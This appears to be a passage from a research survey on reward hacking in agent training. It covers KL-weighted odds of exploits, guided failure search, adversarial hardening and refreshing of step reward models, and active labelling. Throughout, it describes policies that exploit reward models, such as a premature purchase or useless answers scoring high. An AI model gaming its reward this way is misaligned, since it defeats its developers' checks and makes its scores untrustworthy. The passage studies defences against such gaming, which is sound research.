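The example assumes that everything except the exploit scores 0.35. Suppose instead that a quarter of the agent's rollouts are honest successes that score 0.95, and the rest score 0.15. The average is still about 0.35, but the exploit no longer outscores the honest successes. At a KL weight of 0.05, training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. Honest successes end up with almost all of the probability, and the exploit ends up with 0.04%.

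An exploit is therefore most dangerous when honest success is rare or when the reward model scores honest success below the exploit. This fits the collapse of the mathematics policies trained on problems they could hardly ever solve. A developer could reduce the danger without finding any negatives, by starting with easier tasks or more demonstrations.

### Finding rare failures in fewer episodes

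Rare failures take far fewer runs to find if the developer can predict where they will occur. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with two simulated agents, one driving a car and the other keeping a humanoid body upright. A failure was a crash or a fall, which the simulator could check exactly.

Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track. The finished humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely to train a predictor on. Earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often, so they used existing records from the agent's training. Their search drew many ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

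The table shows results for the median of five agents in each setting.

| Search | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random, episodes | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided, episodes | 5 | 33 |
| Random, time | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Guided, time | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Guided, including predictor training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

Guided search needed about 200 times fewer episodes for driving and over 3,000 times fewer for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, it was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. This saving would matter more on slow websites than in these fairly fast simulators.

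The result supports both attacking and refreshing. Attacking found failures that random testing would usually have missed, but it relied on data that ordinary training had already produced. A web-agent developer could similarly train a failure predictor on old rollouts, use it to screen proposed actions that the reward model scores highly, and execute only those it rates as risky. The predictor would serve the same purpose as Adv-RM's comparison model, and the final decision would depend on an outcome check.

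Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method, which depends on new failures resembling old ones, is insufficient when the final agent fails in completely different ways. They also tried a simpler search that reran the starting conditions on which the agent had failed during training. For the humanoid, this search took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing, but it found none for one of the five agents because that agent had learned to handle all of those cases.

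Their experiments looked for an agent's mistakes, whereas hard-negative training needs mistakes that the reward model also misses. These mistakes are rarer, so guidance could help more, but the predictor would have fewer examples to learn from.

### Failures that no policy would reach

Uesato and colleagues drew their starting conditions from the agent's normal environment, so every failure they found could have happened in ordinary use. An attacker that chooses its own actions may find failures that the policy would never produce. Training on these failures uses compute and may make the reward model worse on ordinary steps.

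The KL formula offers a way to screen them. If the exploit's probability p under the current policy is small and all other behaviour scores lower by Δ, the exploit can take over more than half of the policy's behaviour only if

ln p + Δ/β > 0

For the purchase without a size, ln p is −9.2, so the sum is 2.8 at a KL weight of 0.05 and −6.2 at a weight of 0.2. The developer can calculate p for an attacker's trajectory without running anything, by adding up the log probabilities the policy assigns to its actions. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Δ is at most 1, so at a weight of 0.05 the odds can grow by a factor of at most e²⁰, about 485 million. Gibberish that the policy would write less than once in 485 million attempts therefore poses little threat in a single training run.

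This test can underestimate the danger. There may be thousands of ways to carry out the same exploit, each very unlikely but together fairly common. Neural networks also generalise, so reinforcing one premature purchase can make others more likely. Δ can also exceed 1 for a whole trajectory because step scores are summed. It would therefore be reasonable to discard only the trajectories that fail the test by a wide margin.

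If training on an attacker's negatives lowers the score of a good action by 0.1, the same formula with a KL weight of 0.05 cuts the odds of that action by a factor of e², or about 7, relative to actions whose scores stay the same. An agent could stop doing something useful, such as checking the returns policy, because it often appears in failed trajectories. Refreshing is less likely to cause this because its data contain good and bad actions in roughly the proportions that the policy produces. Too many attacks also made Adv-RM's policies worse.

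A well-chosen set of attacks can instead make policy training steadier. Tamber and colleagues found that policies trained against their hardened reward models generally stayed closer to the reference policy at both KL weights they tried, as one would expect if hardening reduced the score advantage of exploits. Stronger adversarial training kept policies closer still, but an automated judge did not significantly prefer the resulting answers, so the extra robustness brought no clear benefit to users.

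### Comparisons at equal budget

No published experiment seems to compare attacked, refreshed and actively sampled step reward models on an equal budget. Several experiments come close to making part of this comparison, but none of them involve web or phone agents.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker adds to a reward that already changes during training. The reward is a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a language model writes for each medical task. In one version, the instructions for writing tasks and rubrics changed in response to the policy's graded answers, which resembles refreshing. The full version added an attacker that wrote useless but high-scoring answers, and repaired the rubrics in response.

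| Training | Score on HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 0.424 |
| Instructions that change with the policy | 0.506 |
| The same, with an attacker | 0.533 |

Three quarters of the total gain came without an attacker. Adding the attacker produced the rest, but it required extra compute because the system writes and grades at least two additional answers for every task. Additional ordinary training with the same compute might have produced a similar gain, so this result slightly favours trying refreshing first. After the first repair, the attacker still found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, although repairs greatly reduced its average advantage over an honest answer.

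Retraining the reward model on the policy's own samples may not be the best option when resources are limited. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares it with a method that corrects the reward model for changes in the policy. In summarisation, a version of the correction method trained for 200,000 samples, as did a baseline that retrains the reward model on the policy's outputs with synthetic labels. The correction method had the higher win rate in the main results. An attacker that outperforms simple retraining might therefore still do worse than a method that uses the same data better.

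*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates a chat reward model using answers that policy training has already produced. One of its baselines takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. This costs almost nothing because it needs no new labels, but if an answer scored high by exploiting the reward model, this training would raise its score further. Refreshing a reward model without reliable labels can therefore be worse than not refreshing it.

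The clearest equal-budget result concerns labels and comes from Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. They started with 100,000 mathematics solutions and had a stronger model label only those the reward model was uncertain about. The reward model had several output layers, each giving its own score. The stronger model labeled a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average score was between 0.05 and 0.95 or the scores differed enough.

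With half of the labels, this approach reached an F1 of 0.673 on ProcessBench, the same as labelling everything and 3.3% better than choosing half of the solutions at random. These settings were the best of twelve, but most of the others also beat random selection.

Duan and colleagues' selection rule saves labels but not rollouts, since the reward model has to score a solution before its uncertainty can be measured. This suits refreshing, where the rollouts already exist and the developer has to choose which ones to label. But the rule would skip a wrong step that every output layer scored at 0.97, which is the kind of step an attacker looks for. The rule is therefore useful for training reward models in general but gives little protection against their most confident mistakes. A developer who already has outcome checks could add high-scoring failures to the selection with almost no extra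 work, provided that a second check removes successes mislabelled as failures.

An attacker can also reduce the number of checks needed when each output contains many things to check. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to pick a fact in a generated biography that is probably wrong, and an external program checks only the facts the critic picks. Across two model sizes and two biography lengths, this used 3.7 to 7.1 times fewer checks than verifying every fact, and the biographies were slightly more accurate. The critic attacks the policy's answers directly, without a learned reward model. For a web agent, it could propose which requirement a purchase violates, but it would avoid far fewer checks on a shopping task with only four requirements than on a biography with nearly thirty facts.
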